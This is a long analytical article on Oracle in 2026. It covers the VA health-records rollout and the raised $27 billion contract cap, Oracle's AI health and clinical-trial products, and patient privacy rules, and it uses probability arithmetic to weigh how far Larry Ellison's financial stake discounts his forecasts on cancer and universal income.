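*VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky* (Olsen, 2026) reported the year's second group of deployments in June, and *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 3 medical centers in Indiana* (Hughes, 2026) reported the third in August. Deployments in Cleveland and Anchorage brought the year's total to 13 medical centers, according to *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (Will, 2026).

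| | Medical centers added | Total using Oracle's system |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 6 | 6 |
| Spring 2026 | 4 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 4 | 14 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 17 |
| Autumn 2026 | 2 | 19 |
| Planned for 2027 | 26 | 45 |

VA wants to finish installing Oracle's health-records system by 2031. If it meets its plan for 2027, about 125 medical centers will still need the system, so it will have to add around 31 a year for four years, well over twice the 2026 pace.

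VA's secretary, Doug Collins, said in November that the Cleveland and Anchorage launches "had no problems at all". He credits a decision to make about 90% of the system identical at every hospital. That should help, because VA can test one version thoroughly instead of repairing many. The department also completed four groups of launches without another pause.

But it is too early to call the system safe. The inspector general's report on the lost orders appeared 21 months after the Spokane launch, so a few quiet weeks in Cleveland are weak evidence. In a 2024 survey cited by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, 58% of users thought the system increased the risk to patients. In the autumn of 2026, an association of VA doctors and dentists asked for a pause until VA had fixed the existing sites and outsiders had reviewed patient safety (Graham,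 2026, *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system*). VA's deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, dismissed people with concerns about the Cleveland launch as "luddites", but independent reviews would be a better answer to those concerns.

### From $10 billion to $27 billion

In August 2026 VA raised the limit on what it can pay Oracle from $10 billion to $27 billion. It was also seeking to extend the contract through 2031 (Graham, 2026, *VA seeks to extend its Oracle health record contract through 2031*). VA expected to reach the old limit by the end of 2026, which it blamed on "unanticipated complexities" and heavy customization for individual sites. The higher limit doesn't commit VA to spend the money.

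The cost of the whole program is less certain. VA told some members of Congress in September 2025 that the rollout would cost $37.2 billion through 2031. Lawrence adds about $11 billion to keep the system running, for a total of $48 billion. By November 2026, VA's estimate was $56.5 billion, and federal auditors were still waiting for the records behind it (Oliverio, 2026, *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B*). Democratic committee staff say VA never told them that Oracle might receive nearly $27 billion.

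Lawmakers are especially angry about a promise that Mike Sicilia, now joint chief executive, made in 2022. He told the Senate committee on veterans' affairs that Oracle would absorb the cost of "performance or workflow" problems above the original $10 billion. Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Republican, has accused him of lying.

Whether Oracle broke the promise depends on what the extra $17 billion is for. Sicilia said Oracle would pay for repairs and for changes to make the software usable, but several more years of service and a faster schedule would cost more even if the software worked perfectly. VA's documents mention both deployment problems and the faster schedule. Without a breakdown of the $17 billion, neither Van Orden's accusation nor a defense of Oracle is well supported.

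On 2 September, after Verma didn't appear at a hearing, the House committee voted 19–0 to subpoena Ellison and Sicilia. Ellison was under subpoena when he talked with her in Las Vegas. He had given $45 million to a group backing Donald Trump's 2024 campaign before VA raised the limit, according to *Subpoenas Served* (House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026). That sequence doesn't show that the donation led to the increase. Sicilia testified on 19 November that Oracle's leaders had not influenced the negotiations (Oliverio, *Oracle leaders did not influence negotiations on overrun VA contract, CEO testifies*, 2026). Ellison was due before the House committee on 10 December.

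### What Oracle was selling in autumn 2026

VA uses the older Cerner software, so the trouble there is better evidence of how Oracle manages a huge installation than of how good its new EHR is. Oracle describes the new EHR as having AI in every part. Oracle (2025) announced in November 2025 that the system had the certification it needed for US outpatient clinics. It planned to add the functions that hospitals need during 2026, according to OPEN MINDS's *Oracle Health Launches an AI Powered EHR for Ambulatory Care*. Clinics are a much easier place to start because they have no wards or operating rooms.

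On the September 2026 earnings call, Sicilia said Oracle would launch a care management system called Magenta at its health conference later that month. Long reports that he described Magenta as more than an EHR, saying it connects clinical research with care and lets medical staff use AI as their main way of working with the system. Sicilia named no hospital that was running Magenta, so in October it was safer to treat it as announced than as in use.

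At the same conference, on 23 September, Oracle (2026) announced an EHR for cancer care. It is meant to combine a patient's information, AI and advice on treatment decisions, according to *Oracle Unveils New Oncology EHR With Embedded AI* (Kobus-McAllister, 2026).

With AI as the interface, a doctor asks for what she wants instead of clicking through menus. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How Oracle Health differs from Epic, per Larry Ellison*, Ellison describes a computer that logs the doctor in by recognizing her face. When she asks for an X-ray, the AI has to work out which patient and which image she means, then fetch and display it. The doctor will probably notice if it brings up the wrong X-ray, but a wrong dose is easier to miss, so reading the order back before entering it is an important safeguard.

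Oracle was already selling some of this. In August, it updated its AI assistant for US doctors with dictation, help with reviewing charts and automatic billing codes for outpatient visits (Oracle, 2026). From September, US nurses could use the assistant to search charts by voice and write summaries, according to *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool* (Hughes, 2026).

In August, Oracle (2026) declared its AI patient portal "generally available" in the US, but Ellison said in late October that a portal would reach its first users in November. If he meant the same product, it had been available for over two months without any users.

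Sicilia also told analysts that Oracle's complex health installations used to take a high double-digit number of months and now take fewer than ten. He gave no average across customers, and VA's plan still runs to 2031. He promised AI tools to speed up installations across Oracle's applications. Faster installation could matter more than any single feature, because the time and disruption of a move are the main reasons hospitals stay with Epic. But if Epic uses AI to shorten its own installations, Oracle's customers will find it easier to leave too.

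### From a patient's record to a clinical trial

In Las Vegas, Ellison described a system that would let patients join clinical trials from anywhere. It would have to find suitable patients, reach them at hospitals that don't use Oracle, get their agreement, and send their results to the researchers.

Finding patients is slow because every trial has strict entry rules. A lung cancer trial might want patients with a particular mutation, no earlier chemotherapy and healthy kidneys. Software can easily check a kidney test because the EHR stores the result as a number. Details such as how far a tumor has spread may appear only in a doctor's notes, and AI can help by reading them. Staff then check the possible matches.

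Suppose a hospital sees 300 new lung cancer patients a year and 2% have the right mutation. That leaves six. If half of them meet the other rules and a third of those agree to join, the hospital supplies one patient a year. A trial that needs 200 patients would take two centuries there but two years across 100 such hospitals. (The numbers are invented, but many cancer trials face this problem.)

Oracle therefore has to include hospitals that use Epic. US rules require certified EHRs to let approved software request data in a standard format called FHIR. If the hospital allows it, Oracle's software can use this connection to retrieve a patient's diagnoses, drugs and test results from Epic's software without moving the whole record. Notes and genetic reports are less uniform than drug lists, so Oracle's software may miss some of the information a trial needs.

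Once a patient joins a trial, the hospital has to report test results and side effects to the trial's own database. Staff often retype them from the EHR. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle upgrades platform with AI, EHR integration* describes a connector, announced in August 2025, that transfers the data directly into Clinical One, Oracle's trial software. This is a less dramatic improvement than AI matching, but it removes the tedious retyping and the errors that come with it.

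Matching patients with trials was less advanced. According to Oracle (2025), the company agreed in November 2025 to work with the Cancer Center Informatics Society, a nonprofit that links US cancer centers. The society's *Shaping Tomorrow's Cancer Care with Oracle* lists "AI-enabled patient matching" among the tasks for one of its working groups, so the partners were still developing at least part of it. Massive Bio (2025) had already launched an app that uses records from Oracle's EHR to match cancer patients with trials.

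| Part of the system | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sending EHR data to trial software | Announced as a product in August 2025 |
| Matching through Massive Bio's app | Launched in August 2025 |
| AI matching with US cancer centers | In planning |
| Joining trials from hospitals that use Epic | Described by Ellison; no number of patients given |
| African trial network | Described by Ellison; no number of trials given |

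### The African network

The African trial network is hard to assess because Or-El reports that Oracle is involved but gives no number of trials, hospitals or patients. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but hosts only a few percent of its clinical trials. More trials there would help with the problem Ellison raised, that researchers test drugs on too narrow a range of people.

Besides software, a trial needs trained staff, laboratories, a reliable supply of the drug and approval from local authorities. Many African hospitals still keep paper records, so a program that searches electronic health records would miss their patients. Oracle's involvement in a network therefore doesn't mean that patients anywhere on the continent could join a trial.

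### Consent and privacy

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets a hospital share records with a company that works for it, such as an EHR seller. The company may use them only as the law and its contract with the hospital allow. For example, Oracle can't freely search VA's records just because VA runs its software.

Research has stricter rules. Researchers generally need a patient's written permission to use an identifiable record, unless a review board waives this requirement. They may look through records to prepare a study, but they can't take identifiable information out of the hospital. A patient's own doctor, however, can suggest a trial. The simplest legal design is therefore for the software to run inside the hospital and alert the doctor, who talks to the patient.

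Agreeing to release a record is also different from agreeing to join a trial, and Massive Bio's sign-up form makes the distinction explicit. AI can speed up the search for patients, but patients themselves must give informed consent before joining, which means hearing about the treatment, its risks and the alternatives.

The rules are looser for de-identified records, which are stripped of names, addresses and other identifying details. Companies can generally use these for research without asking each patient. Cerner was already collecting such records from participating hospitals before Oracle bought it. Patients with rare cancers have more reason to worry, because an unusual diagnosis combined with an age and a region might identify them.

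When a patient sends a record to an outside app that isn't working for a hospital or insurer, HIPAA usually doesn't cover the app, but consumer protection law does. In Africa, trials have to satisfy each country's ethics committees and privacy laws, so a network covering ten countries may need ten sets of approvals.

Oracle says its patient portal stores no personal medical data outside its own system or in other companies' models, according to Pipeline, a trade publication. That promise is about storage, so it doesn't by itself rule out another company's model briefly processing the data to answer a question.

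Keeping the data with Oracle also doesn't guarantee its safety. Bruce (2026) reports in *Oracle Health in the last 30 days* that the list of health systems affected by a breach of Cerner data had grown to 25 by July 2026. Connecting many more hospitals would make a system more useful to researchers, but it would also give thieves more reason to target it.

### How large the business is

Oracle publishes no separate revenue figure for health. Sicilia said in September 2026 that the health business was accelerating and that revenue from industry applications had grown by more than 20% over the year. But industry applications also include software for banks, hotels and others, and Oracle doesn't publish their revenue separately either.

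Cerner contributed $5.9 billion to Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2023, the last year with a useful figure. If health still brought in about that much a year, it would account for roughly $1.5 billion, or 8%, of Oracle's $19.3 billion in revenue for the quarter to August 2026. Cloud infrastructure brought in $7.4 billion that quarter, about five times the health estimate. The actual health figure could easily be a few hundred million dollars higher or lower.

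The VA contract is large for the health-records business. If VA spent the extra $17 billion evenly over five years, Oracle would receive $3.4 billion a year, more than half of Cerner's revenue in fiscal 2023. Oracle's cloud infrastructure business took in that much revenue in about six weeks in the summer of 2026. Doubling health revenue would add about $1.5 billion a quarter, while cloud infrastructure's quarterly revenue had grown by $4.1 billion in the past year.

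## Ellison's own stake and the weight of his forecasts

Larry Ellison owned about 38% of Oracle when he spoke in Las Vegas, so every $10 change in the share price made him $11.6 billion richer or poorer. With that much at stake, he would probably have been optimistic about AI in public regardless of the evidence. His making these forecasts should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of how likely they are to come true.

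### 1.16 billion shares

Oracle published its latest proxy statement, a document that US companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting, on 25 September 2026. It lists 1,158,375,174 shares under Ellison's control, or 38.2% of the total, as Ehsan reports in *Larry Ellison Borrowed Against His Tesla and SpaceX Stock* (2026).

Ellison's percentage stake in Oracle had recently shrunk. Oracle sold $20 billion of new stock over the summer at $141 a share, according to *Oracle gave Larry Ellison and his new co-CEOs nearly $1 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Without those new shares, about 142 million in all, he would have owned about 40% of the company.

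Ellison's pay matters very little compared with his Oracle shares. He was the company's executive chair and chief technology officer in 2025 (Oracle, 2025). In fiscal 2026 his salary rose from $1 to $950,000 and he received a $4.9 million bonus. A half-cent rise in the share price would be worth more to him than that bonus. He also has stock options that Oracle valued at $117.8 million when it granted them, but their exercise price is $280, so he would gain nothing by exercising them unless the share price more than doubled.

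The dividend is much larger. At $0.50 a share each quarter, he gets about $2.3 billion a year before tax.

### The share price

Oracle's shares peaked on 10 September 2025, the day after the company reported that its backlog had grown by $317 billion in three months. The table shows the value of Ellison's 2026 holding at different share prices since then.

| Date | Share price | Value of Ellison's shares |
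|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2025 (peak) | about $345 | $400 billion |
| 31 May 2026 | about $226 | $262 billion |
| 16 July 2026 | $124.21 | $144 billion |
| 25 September 2026 | $137.10 | $159 billion |
| 20 October 2026 | $131.14 | $152 billion |
| Around the talk on 27 October | $126 to $131 | $146 billion to $151 billion |

(The May price is an estimate. Gerut gives the value of the finance chief's stock award at the end of May and again in late September, and the rest is arithmetic.)

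Oracle's share price fell from $345 to $124.21, cutting the value of Ellison's shares by about $256 billion, or 64%. He could never have collected the full $400 billion they were worth at the peak, because trying to sell that much stock would have driven the price down. Nearly half of the fall came in the seven weeks after the end of May, when Oracle said it would raise another $40 billion and S&P cut the company's credit rating.

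The shares had also lost all their gains from the big AI contracts. Gerut puts the total return for fiscal 2026 at 38%, which implies a price of roughly $165 at the end of May 2025, before Oracle signed most of those contracts. At $130, the shares were about a fifth below that price.

Griffin (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE:ORCL) Shares Up 3.6%*, reports that the shares rose from $126.06 to $130.59 around the time of the talk. The rise is hard to credit to Ellison's forecasts, since Oracle also announced its deal with Google that week. On 28 October the shares rose about 10%, which added roughly $15 billion to Ellison's fortune in a day. Investors seem to have cared more about Oracle's finances than about Ellison's views on cancer. wallstreetONLINE's *Umsatzziel treibt Oracle um 10,01 % nach oben* (2026) attributes the jump to the revenue target that Oracle gave investors, and other coverage credits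 the limit on new fundraising.

### Borrowing against the shares

Ellison rarely sells Oracle stock. He borrows against it to pay for investments and living expenses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ellison’s Vow to Backstop Paramount Bid Would Reshape Wealth* (2025). By September 2026 he had pledged 413 million shares, about 36% of his holding, as security for personal loans. A year earlier he had pledged 346 million.

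A pledge gives the lender a claim on the shares if the borrower doesn't repay. If the price falls far enough, the lender can ask for more security, and a borrower who has none to give may have to sell shares. Ellison may have pledged the extra 67 million shares because his lenders wanted more security for the same loans after such a large fall, not because he borrowed more. At the September 2025 peak, 346 million shares were worth $119 billion, whereas 413 million were worth only $54 billion at $130.59.

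Oracle doesn't disclose how much Ellison owes. The proxy statement describes the loans as funding for outside business ventures, and the board thinks he can repay them without using the pledged shares. If his lenders wanted the pledged stock to stay worth $54 billion, he could pledge more shares until the price fell to about $47, when he would have none left to pledge. A forced sale therefore looked unlikely in October 2026.

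Ehsan also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ellison had pledged shares in Tesla and SpaceX, Elon Musk's car and rocket companies, as collateral for loans. Nobody has published the number of shares or the size of the loans. Tesla is developing humanoid robots, so his Tesla shares give him some financial interest in robots as well as in computing.

### The Warner Bros. guarantee

Much of the recent borrowing appears to be for his son. David Ellison runs the film and television company Paramount Skydance, which spent most of a year trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO and CNN. Warner preferred an offer from Netflix and doubted Paramount's. Grantham-Philips (2025) reported that in December 2025 Larry Ellison gave an "irrevocable personal guarantee" of $40.4 billion of the equity financing, the part that comes from shareholders rather than lenders. The guarantee also covered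 any claims for damages against Paramount. He agreed that, while the deal was pending, he would not revoke his family trust or move its assets in a way that weakened the guarantee, according to Bloomberg Government's *WBD Up on Ellison’s $40.4b Guarantee for Paramount’s Offer* (2025).

That was a large promise even for him. He could have covered $40.4 billion with about 10% of his Oracle shares at the peak share price, but would have needed 27% of them at $130.59.

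Netflix withdrew after Paramount raised its offer to $31 a share, and the takeover closed on 6 October 2026, three weeks before the Las Vegas talk. The deal cost $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including debt, according to *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). The combined company, now called Skydance, sold $47 billion of new shares at $12 each. Ehsan cites a Bloomberg estimate that the Ellisons put in about $17 billion, so other investors covered much of the amount Larry Ellison had guaranteed. One of them, the private equity firm RedBird, raised its total commitment to $6 billion, according to *RedBird Triples Commitment in Skydance to $6 Billion* (Manfredi, 2026).

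A guarantee of this kind normally ends once the buyer has paid, so Ellison probably no longer owed anything under it when he spoke. By 21 October, Skydance's shares were 41% below the $12 issue price, a paper loss of about $7 billion on the $17 billion investment. A $6 rise in Oracle's share price would offset that loss.

### The Oxford institute

Ellison also funds medical research, mainly through the Ellison Institute of Technology. It grew out of his $200 million gift in 2016 to the University of Southern California for a cancer research center under the oncologist David Agus. Its main campus is now in Oxford, England. In December 2024 the institute agreed to put at least £130 million into joint research with the University of Oxford, and by 2025 it had expanded its plans for the campus and research to about £10 billion over a decade.

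The institute works on health, food, climate and the use of AI in government. Its medical aims include earlier diagnosis, new treatments and better vaccines. In 2025 it committed £118 million to an Oxford project that uses AI to study how the immune system responds to bacteria such as pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia. The institute is a company and hopes to earn money from some of its discoveries. Oracle supplies it with computing.

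Ten billion pounds is about $13 billion. Ellison could have raised that by selling 38 million shares at the 2025 peak, but he would have had to sell 100 million in October 2026. His dividends could probably cover £1 billion a year as long as Oracle keeps paying them, though some of his income also has to go toward his loans.

The institute counts both for and against him as a forecaster. It gives him another reason to promote medical AI, and some of the research may make money. But he was paying for cancer research six years before Oracle bought Cerner, so his interest can't have started as a way to sell hospital software. He also has access to good scientists, who could tell him if his hopes were unrealistic. Outsiders can't easily know whether he asks them, or whether they feel free to answer honestly when he pays for their work.

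### How an interest affects testimony

English courts once refused to hear witnesses who stood to gain from a case, for fear that they would lie. Parliament dropped the rule in 1843, and since then juries have heard such witnesses and decided for themselves how far to discount them. Probability theory offers a way to work out the size of the discount:

Posterior odds = prior odds × (chance he would say it if true ÷ chance he would say it if false)

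A listener's prior odds are their odds before hearing the speaker, and their posterior odds are their odds afterwards. A 10% belief equals odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose a listener gives a forecast a 10% chance of coming true. She thinks Ellison would make it with a probability of 0.95 if it were true and 0.90 if it were false. Hearing him make it multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. Her odds rise from 0.111 to 0.117, which raises her belief from 10% to only about 10.5%.

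These probabilities are invented, but it is easy to see how they could arise. Nobody can observe in 2026 whether most cancers will be gone in 2036, so any speaker has to rely on how the research looks now. Suppose the research would look promising 60% of the time if the forecast were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Someone who makes the forecast only when the research looks promising would then be three times as likely to make it if it were true. Hearing it from him would raise the listener's belief from 10% to 25%.

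Suppose another speaker has shares to support, so he always makes the forecast when the research looks promising and makes it seven times out of eight when it doesn't. His chance of making the forecast is 0.95 if it is true (0.6 plus seven-eighths of 0.4) and 0.90 if it is false (0.2 plus seven-eighths of 0.8). He has seen the same research as the first speaker, but because of his stake, the listener can learn little of what he knows from his forecast.

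| What the listener hears | Chance if true | Chance if false | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast, from someone who makes it only when research looks promising | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25% |
| The forecast, from a speaker with a large stake | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.5% |
| The speaker with a large stake declines to make it | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5.3% |

The last row shows why people pay attention when someone speaks against his own interest. If Ellison had told the conference that AI would do little for cancer patients, his forecast would have been much more informative.

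A listener might reasonably think 0.95 and 0.90 are too harsh on him. If he had a 0.90 probability of making the forecast when it was true and 0.60 when it was false, her belief would rise further, to 14%, but the forecast would still be unlikely.

A speaker's financial interest usually makes a statement less informative, so hearing Ellison's forecast should leave a listener's belief in it close to where it began. His shares are also not evidence that he is wrong. A listener who lowered her belief from 10% to 5% would be assuming that Ellison is about twice as likely to make the forecast if it is false as if it is true, and there is no good reason to think so.

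Hearing the same forecast from several executives also adds little evidence. Ten independent forecasts, each as weak as Ellison's, would raise a 10% belief to 16%. But the heads of AI companies and their suppliers read the same research, and many of them profit from the same boom, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions, and perhaps little stronger than one.

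### What his money says about his beliefs

Ellison's defenders could point out that he has risked more on AI than almost anyone. That is some evidence that he is sincere, because if he privately expected AI to disappoint, he would have good reason to sell his shares before everyone else found out.

Ellison has other reasons to keep his shares, though, which weakens the evidence. He helped found Oracle in 1977, so nearly all the value of his shares is taxable gain. On a sale of $7.5 billion, he would owe up to $1.8 billion in US federal tax alone. He is 82, and under current US law his heirs would owe no income tax on gains made before his death. Selling would also reduce his control of the company.

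In September 2026 Ellison cancelled a plan to sell up to 50 million Oracle shares, worth about $7.5 billion, and said none had been sold under it, according to Business Standard's *Larry Ellison cancels plan to sell Oracle stock* (2026). He cancelled it a day after it became public, according to Tiarsmith's *Larry Ellison Cancels Plan To Sell $7.5 Billion In Oracle Stock* (2026). The plan covered only about 4% of his holding, and he might have wanted cash for many reasons, given his large loans and his family's new film studio. The plan therefore does not show that he had lost faith in AI. The cancellation is also weak evidence of renewed faith, since he may just have wanted to avoid alarming other shareholders.

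The value of his shares also depends on how Oracle performs rather than on whether his forecasts come true. Oracle could do very well by renting out chips even if cancer remained common and no government paid a universal income. AI could also cure diseases using computers owned by Oracle's competitors.

Ellison could be completely sincere and still be wrong. He kept his shares when they were at $345, and they then lost 64% of their value. His large stake didn't protect him from that loss, though the loss doesn't prove he was wrong about Oracle in the long run. A stake can also shape what a person believes. Someone who spends his days hearing good news about AI from people who want his company's chips may become sincerely overconfident.

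### When the interested speaker knows more

People with a stake in a subject often know the most about it. Ellison can see how many chips customers are ordering and what they will pay, and he talks to the heads of AI companies and to the scientists at his institute. Ignoring everyone with a stake would exclude most of the people who build AI and most cancer researchers, who need grants.

This reply is strongest where Ellison has information that others lack, such as about the demand for computing. It is weaker for cancer, because drug developers run the decisive trials and publish many of the results, and weaker still for taxes, which legislatures decide. Even where he knows more than his listeners, his forecast tells them almost nothing if he would make it whether his private information was good or bad. He could avoid this problem by publishing the information itself, for example the number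 of patients his software has matched with trials.

His arguments are a separate matter, because a listener can check them without trusting him. The arithmetic in his house example doesn't depend on whether he owns shares, and what Oracle sells has no bearing on whether he is right that clinical trials draw on too few kinds of patients.

Ellison's motives give a listener a reason to look for what he left out. A speaker with a stake in the outcome can mislead by choosing only the true statements that help him. A listener who checked only the arithmetic in the house example would not have noticed that it left out the price of land.

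### January 2025 to October 2026

If Ellison's forecasts merely followed Oracle's business, they should have changed as the business did. Three public appearances allow a rough test.

Ellison made the first of these forecasts at the White House on 21 January 2025, when President Trump announced Stargate with him, Sam Altman and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank. Ellison said AI would make it possible to find cancer early with a blood test, sequence the tumor's genes and design a vaccine for each patient. He said robots could then make the vaccine in about 48 hours. He didn't say when patients could get one.

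| | January 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's position | Launching Stargate, before its largest AI contracts | $455 billion backlog, shares near their peak | $664 billion backlog, shares down about 62% from their peak |
| What he was promoting | Data centers | AI that works with customers' private data | Modules for hospitals, including one for cancer |
| On cancer | Early blood tests and personal vaccines | Earlier detection | Most types gone in five to ten years |
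| Date given | None | None | 2031 to 2036 |

Ellison's examples followed what Oracle was selling. His 2025 slides for financial analysts (Oracle, 2025) featured AI models that reason over a customer's private data, a natural use for a company's database. A year later he talked at length about software for hospitals. Similarly, in 2008, when Oracle had little cloud business, he mocked the excitement over cloud computing as a fashion. He was partly objecting to a new name for old technology, but renting out cloud computing later became Oracle's fastest-growing business.

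The optimism about cancer is harder to explain this way. It was already there in January 2025, and his claims don't seem to have grown with the backlog. Oracle signed its largest contracts between the first and second appearances, yet what The National reported him saying about cancer in October 2025 was milder than the White House version. (A news report may of course have left out the bolder parts.)

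Ellison's boldest forecast, and the only one with a date, came when the shares had fallen by more than half and Oracle badly needed investors' confidence. That timing fits the suspicion that he was trying to help the company. But AI had also improved a great deal that year, including in mathematics, and someone with no Oracle shares might well have become more confident too. Three appearances are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

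### Which forecasts have come due

Ellison has almost no track record for judging his forecasts. His January 2025 vaccine forecast had no deadline, so nobody can show that it was wrong. His 2022 proposal for a national health-records database also had no deadline, though four years later Oracle was still connecting hospitals' separate systems.

At the White House, he also said ten data center buildings were under construction in Abilene and that the number would grow to 20. Oracle's campus there will have only eight, although Microsoft's expansion next door may bring the site closer to his figure. Stargate's partners said they would invest $500 billion over four years, a period that ends in January 2029.

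Only Oracle's financial forecasts have come due. Oracle met its September 2025 forecast for cloud infrastructure revenue in fiscal 2026, but it made that forecast three months into the year, with many of the contracts already signed. This is some evidence that Oracle's managers can predict their own sales, but very little that Ellison can predict the end of cancer. The first real test of his cancer forecast comes in October 2031, when the five years he gave are up.

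## How Oracle's position bears on abundance and universal income

To recover what it spends on data centers, Oracle needs a few AI developers to keep paying their bills. Ellison's forecast will come true only if machines take over much of the world's work and governments share out the gains. Oracle can therefore succeed without anyone receiving a universal high income, and even very high profits would be only weak evidence that he is right. The company and the public also have opposite interests in the price of computing, because a fall would help almost everyone except those who rent it out.

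### From AI to an income for everyone

In Ellison's forecast, AI and robots do more of the work, so goods get cheaper and the owners of the machines make more profit. Governments then tax what the machines produce and pay the money out to everyone. Oracle's contracts depend on only part of this forecast.

| Step | Do Oracle's contracts need it? |
|---|---|
| AI and robots do more work | Partly: developers must sell a lot of AI, but nobody has to build a robot |
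| Goods get cheaper | No |
| Profits rise | Only enough for AI developers to pay Oracle |
| Governments tax the gains | No, and a tax could cost Oracle money |
| Everyone receives a high income | No |

If OpenAI can spend half its revenue on Oracle, it needs revenue of about $120 billion a year to cover its average annual Oracle bill. A hundred million people paying $100 a month would provide that amount, which is also less than 1% of the roughly $16 trillion a year that US employers spend on pay and benefits. AI could therefore bring in enough revenue for Oracle as a very good office tool, with nearly everyone still at work.

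Ellison gave no amount for a universal high income, but paying $50,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $13.5 trillion. That is over 40% of US economic output and nearly twice federal spending. If AI doubled the country's output, the same payments would take a little over a fifth of it, which a government could conceivably raise. So the forecast isn't absurd, but it depends on far more growth than Oracle would need to repay its lenders.

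Suppose employers pay OpenAI $160 billion a year for AI that replaces staff who cost them $400 billion. OpenAI can then pay Oracle even in the most expensive years of the contract, and the employers save $240 billion a year. Unless a legislature changes the tax system, the people who lost their jobs get none of those savings.

The reverse could also happen. If other developers gave away models that were as good as OpenAI's and ran on cheap chips, households would get excellent AI for almost nothing. Goods might get cheaper, as Ellison predicts, while OpenAI struggled to charge enough to pay Oracle.

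Oracle has some interest in the last step. If AI put many people out of work and nothing replaced their wages, they would have less to spend on AI or anything else. But every company that sells to consumers has that interest, and no Oracle contract depends on that step.

### Oracle's job cuts

Oracle's staff numbers are some evidence about the first step. The company had 162,000 full-time employees at the end of May 2025 and 141,000 a year later, a fall of 13%, according to The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026). Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that severance and other exit costs rose from $374 million to $1.84 billion over the same year, or about $88,000 for each job. The average payment could be quite different, because 21,000 is a net figure that also reflects hiring and people who left on their own.

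Oracle's annual report gave the company's use of AI as one reason for its smaller workforce. The others, according to RTTNews, included management and product changes, poor performance, new strategies and acquisitions. The Next Web's headline, which says the filing "explicitly" blames AI, is true but omits these other reasons. Oracle didn't say how many jobs AI had replaced. It expected its restructuring plan to cost up to $2.1 billion in total and said it would keep adjusting its workforce.

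Oracle's leaders had already linked AI to smaller teams. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Could Axe 30,000 Jobs as AI Data Centre Costs Surge* (2026) quotes Ellison as saying in March that AI helped Oracle "build more software in less time with fewer people." Computer Weekly quotes joint chief executive Mike Sicilia making much the same point about engineers who use AI coding tools.

Oracle also needed the money for data centers. Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Oracle planned to cut some jobs it expected to need less because of AI. It described the cuts as part of a wider effort by technology companies to offset the cost of AI. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that the cuts would free up $8 billion to $10 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *Oracle's workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout*.

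That estimate looks too high for the cuts Oracle made. It comes to $380,000 to $480,000 per job, at a company where only about a third of employees work in the US. The analysts may have expected larger cuts. At $200,000 per job, cutting 21,000 jobs would save $4.2 billion a year, or 6% of the $70 billion of its own money that Oracle plans to spend on chips and buildings in fiscal 2027.

TD Cowen also estimated that Oracle Health accounted for 8,000 to 10,000 of the departures, according to CXM's *Oracle Cut 21,000 Jobs Last Year*. If so, 38–48% of the net reduction came from a business that was losing hospitals to Epic, and those losses may explain many of its cuts better than AI does. The cuts are fair evidence that a software company can now write programs with fewer engineers, but much weaker evidence that AI can replace workers in general.

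Oracle also designs its new products on the assumption that people will stay in charge of the work. Or-El describes Fusion Claw, which lets AI agents carry out business tasks with the same permissions as the employees they work for. If an employee can approve payments only up to $100,000, the agent has the same limit. The agent is supposed to ask a human before doing anything it doesn't have permission to do.

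Ellison's account of work changed over the year. DataQuest's *AI will solve humanity's toughest problems, not replace us* (2025) reports that he told the previous conference AI would augment people rather than replace them. In October 2026 he promised people an income without work. Oracle had shed 21,000 jobs in a year that ended five months earlier. Severance is a one-time payment, and no robot tax existed to provide anything after it. Ellison wants governments to provide the income, and one company could hardly do it alone, so his promise isn't hypocritical. But the job losses show that a company can cut jobs long before anyone arranges to share the savings.

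### The price of a house

Ellison's house example concerns the second step, cheaper goods. He assumed that labor makes up 80% of a house's cost and that robots would eliminate all of the labor cost, though he allowed for the seller's profit.

Labor's share is much lower. The National Association of Home Builders, a US trade group, found in its 2024 survey that construction made up about 64% of the price of a new single-family house. The lot took about 14% and the builder's profit 11%, and the rest went to overhead, financing and selling. The survey doesn't separate labor from materials, but a common rule of thumb puts labor at 30–50% of construction costs, which would make it at most about 32% of the price.

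| Labor's share of the price | Cost of robots compared with people | Fall in price | A $500,000 house would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (Ellison's figure) | Nothing | 80% | $100,000 |
| 30% | Nothing | 30% | $350,000 |
| 30% | One third | 20% | $400,000 |
| 55% (with labor in materials) | One third | 37% | $317,000 |

The third row is the most realistic for robots that work only on the building site. They replace $150,000 of labor with $50,000 of robots, and everything else costs the same.

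Ellison could reasonably reply that robots will also cut the timber, make the cement and drive the trucks, so part of the price of materials is labor too. Pay makes up about 55–60% of US national income, so the last row uses 55% as a rough guess at labor's total share of a house's price. The price still falls by less than half of what he suggested.

Land prices could reduce the saving further. In the most expensive cities, land is often worth more than the building on it, and robots can't make more of it. Where few plots are available, cheaper construction may let landowners charge more.

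Oracle doesn't build houses or sell construction robots, so its finances have no bearing on this calculation.

### Cheap computing and Oracle's income

A fall in the price of computing would affect Oracle directly. If the business has "no moat", as S&P put it in remarks that Koharki quotes, competitors can cause that fall by charging less. Oracle also mentions low barriers to entry in many of its markets in its annual report. Those barriers are lower in software than in data centers, since very few newcomers can spend $38 billion on a gigawatt of capacity. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google can, and all have more cash than Oracle.

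Oracle might have little room to cut prices. In the hypothetical $6 billion contract, it makes $1.2 billion before interest and tax. If competition cut the price by 20%, the customer would save $1.2 billion and Oracle would make nothing. If the price fell by 25%, Oracle would lose $300 million.

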